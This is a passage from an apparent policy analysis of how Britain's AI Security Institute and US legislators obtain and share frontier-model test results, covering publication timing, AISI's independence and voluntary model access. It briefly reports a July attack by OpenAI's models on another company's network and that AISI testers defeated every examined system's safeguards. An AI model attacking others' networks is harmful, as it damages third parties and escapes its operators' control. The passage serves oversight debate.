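Members of the Liaison Committee also had little time to study AISI's letter, unless they had received it privately, because the government published it only on the afternoon of the hearing. TRT Haber reported that Burnham had seen the Zero Energy results before he gave evidence. AISI published them the day after the hearing, too late for MPs to question him about them in public.

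Individual US senators have pressed the executive for evidence and explanations. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd defended the American testing centre's public work in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He valued its open findings because they help other researchers and compare leading Chinese models with American ones. This comparison suits a Congress concerned about competition with China, but it measures the gap between the two countries, and that gap can stay the same while both countries' models improve rapidly.

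Two months later, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office discussed the July attack by OpenAI's models on another company's network and argued that the federal government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge". It also raised concerns about how the administration had restricted access to two Anthropic models. An incident like the July attack gets legislators' attention more easily than a doubling time, but they can't use it to estimate how many months they have before models can do something worse.

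British MPs can read AISI's public results, but ministers may see the newest ones first. Members of Congress can't rely on their own government's centre for a public trend, because it has stopped publishing its research. Both legislatures would benefit if their committees received the same short set of measures as ministers, at the same time, on a fixed timetable like those that statistical offices use for inflation figures. Officials could still brief ministers at once about an urgent threat and give the committees a confidential version.

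### Doubts about AISI's position

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself on its website as a directorate of the science department, so it is not independent of the government. The government also wants Britain's AI industry to grow. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI capabilities, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Critics could reasonably worry that ministers might delay or soften findings that threatened this policy.

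AISI's record so far counts against that worry. It reported that its testers had defeated the safeguards of every system they examined, and in its letter it stressed the limits of current safety methods, neither of which flatters the industry. AISI may also have an incentive to overstate the danger, because a body that tests for danger is likely to receive more money when ministers are worried. Publishing enough of its methods for others to check them would help with both problems.

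Being inside government also has advantages. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that AISI works with the national security community and companies to assess risks. An independent body might find it harder to obtain secret information or to brief a prime minister within days. It would also risk measuring things without being connected to policymakers, a problem Whittlestone and Clark described in 2021.

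AISI's role is widening. Computer Weekly noted that AISI presented its 2025 trends report as data for decision-makers and avoided policy recommendations. A year later, its directors were advising the prime minister on where AI might lead and drafting voluntary standards for the industry. If AISI helps write the standards, it may find it harder to report that they are not working. Separate teams for measurement and standards, with separate publications, would reduce this risk.

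The more serious doubt is about access to models. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* recounts that in October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described their work with the British and American institutes as voluntary collaborations. The arrangement can work well. The minister who spoke in the Lords in June 2026 said AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release.

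By September it looked less secure. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report with Burnham in the Commons. The interruption may have been short, since AISI was testing the latest generation of models by October.

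In an exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, an MP asked the government whether it could keep relying on voluntary commitments through AISI. The minister replied that regulations already apply to AI where people use it, and that a law passed in 2026 gives the government powers over chatbots. These measures help protect users, but they don't give AISI a right to test unreleased models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), a magazine article, questions whether AISI is still fit for purpose and describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

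Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. The main argument for this is that companies could no longer withdraw access whenever a finding might embarrass them. It would also impose the same duty on developers that cooperate and those that don't.

Supporters of the voluntary system can reply that companies have given AISI more access than a law might have required, and that a hostile relationship could reduce cooperation to the legal minimum. A British law would also do little against an American order. According to Senator Schiff's office, the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On its face, that order covered British testers, regardless of whether Anthropic wanted them to have access.

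A legal duty would therefore help most with models that companies sell in Britain and least with models they use only inside their American laboratories. These internal models are often the most capable, and access to them probably requires an agreement with the US government as well as with the companies.

AISI could meanwhile publish, with each trend, how many leading models it could not test and how long it waited for access to the others. It would not have to name the developers. Legislators would then know when a flat stretch in the trend line might be misleading.
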